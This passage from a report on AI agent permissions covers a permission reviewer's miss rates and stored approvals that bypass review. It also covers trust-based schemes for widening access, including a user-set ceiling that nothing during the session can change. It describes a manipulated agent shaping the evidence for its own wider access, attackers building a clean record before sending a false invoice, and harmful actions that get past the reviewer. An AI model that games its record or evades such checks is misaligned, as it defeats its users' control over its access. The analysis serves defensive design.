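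*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of the same product, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported. A higher rate was to be expected because the test used tasks that were deliberately unclear about how far the agent could go. But the reviewer also missed some damage because it did not check edits to files in the user's project. Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer, whose miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in tests with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

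A stored approval does more harm when the check it skips would have caught more harmful actions. In the AgentDojo results, skipping review would raise the worst success rate by about 5 percentage points, instead of 35.1, if users would have caught only 13.6% of the harmful actions, and by about 31 points if a reviewer would have caught 89%. This rough calculation combines two very different experiments, but it suggests that stored approvals become more dangerous as reviewers improve. Anthropic seems to have reached the same conclusion, because auto mode ignores standing rules that would allow arbitrary code to run.

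Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that, with automatic review, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. People therefore have fewer chances to notice that an agent still has permissions from an earlier part of the job, so the runtime has to revoke them automatically.

### Whether a good record should earn wider permissions

Some proposals would adjust an agent's permissions as it proves more or less trustworthy. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that an agent should keep its access only while it continues to meet certain measures of trust. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) studies a policy that moves a running agent between graded levels of authority as its condition changes. The thresholds for raising and lowering authority differ, so two agents in the same condition may have different permissions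 because of their histories.

Removing permissions after bad performance is easier to justify than adding them after good performance, because removal at worst delays some work. Suppose an agent that pays invoices has made 200 payments without an error. That record is statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5%, and this limit applies only to invoices like the ones the agent has already seen. If none of the 200 was an attack, the record is almost no evidence of how the agent would handle a false account number. An attacker could even send small, genuine invoices to build up the record before sending a false one.

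Zhang and Zhang also object that agents often produce the evidence used to justify widening their permissions. Test results, error rates and task histories may come from the same session that would receive the wider permissions, so a manipulated agent can influence this evidence. An agent's past record also may not apply after its model or tools change.

Their solution is to let a good record matter only below a fixed ceiling. The user sets the ceiling, *B*, when granting the permission. At any later time the runtime may propose a set of active permissions, and the agent receives

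*active* = *proposed* ∩ *B*.

Adding permissions to the proposed set requires evidence, but removing them does not, and nothing that happens during the session can change the ceiling *B*. If the monitor sees every protected action and correctly identifies its effects, no change to the agent can make those effects exceed what the user allowed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adopts a similar ceiling and adds that the extra permissions should end when the evidence for them expires or somebody contradicts it. The agent's own claims do not count as evidence.

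The ceiling *B* limits which permissions the agent can ever hold, and the record affects only how many of them it holds at a given moment. If an attacker can fake the record, the company has to assume that the agent may hold everything in *B* at any time. To rely on a lower limit, the company needs evidence that the agent cannot produce, such as an outside evaluation or a new approval from a person.

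Parkinson and colleagues treat frequent use similarly. If an agent keeps leasing the same permission, their system proposes that the owner make it permanent. It also proposes removing permissions that the agent never uses. The owner decides, because frequent use shows that the agent needs a permission, but not that it is safe for the agent to have it all the time.

In the invoice system, a payer with a good record could reasonably handle bills under 50 euros without confirmation, provided that the account still has to match the company's records. Its record should not raise the 500-euro limit or allow it to add a new supplier. Those restrictions limit the loss if the payer follows the wrong email, and 200 uneventful payments do not make that loss any smaller.
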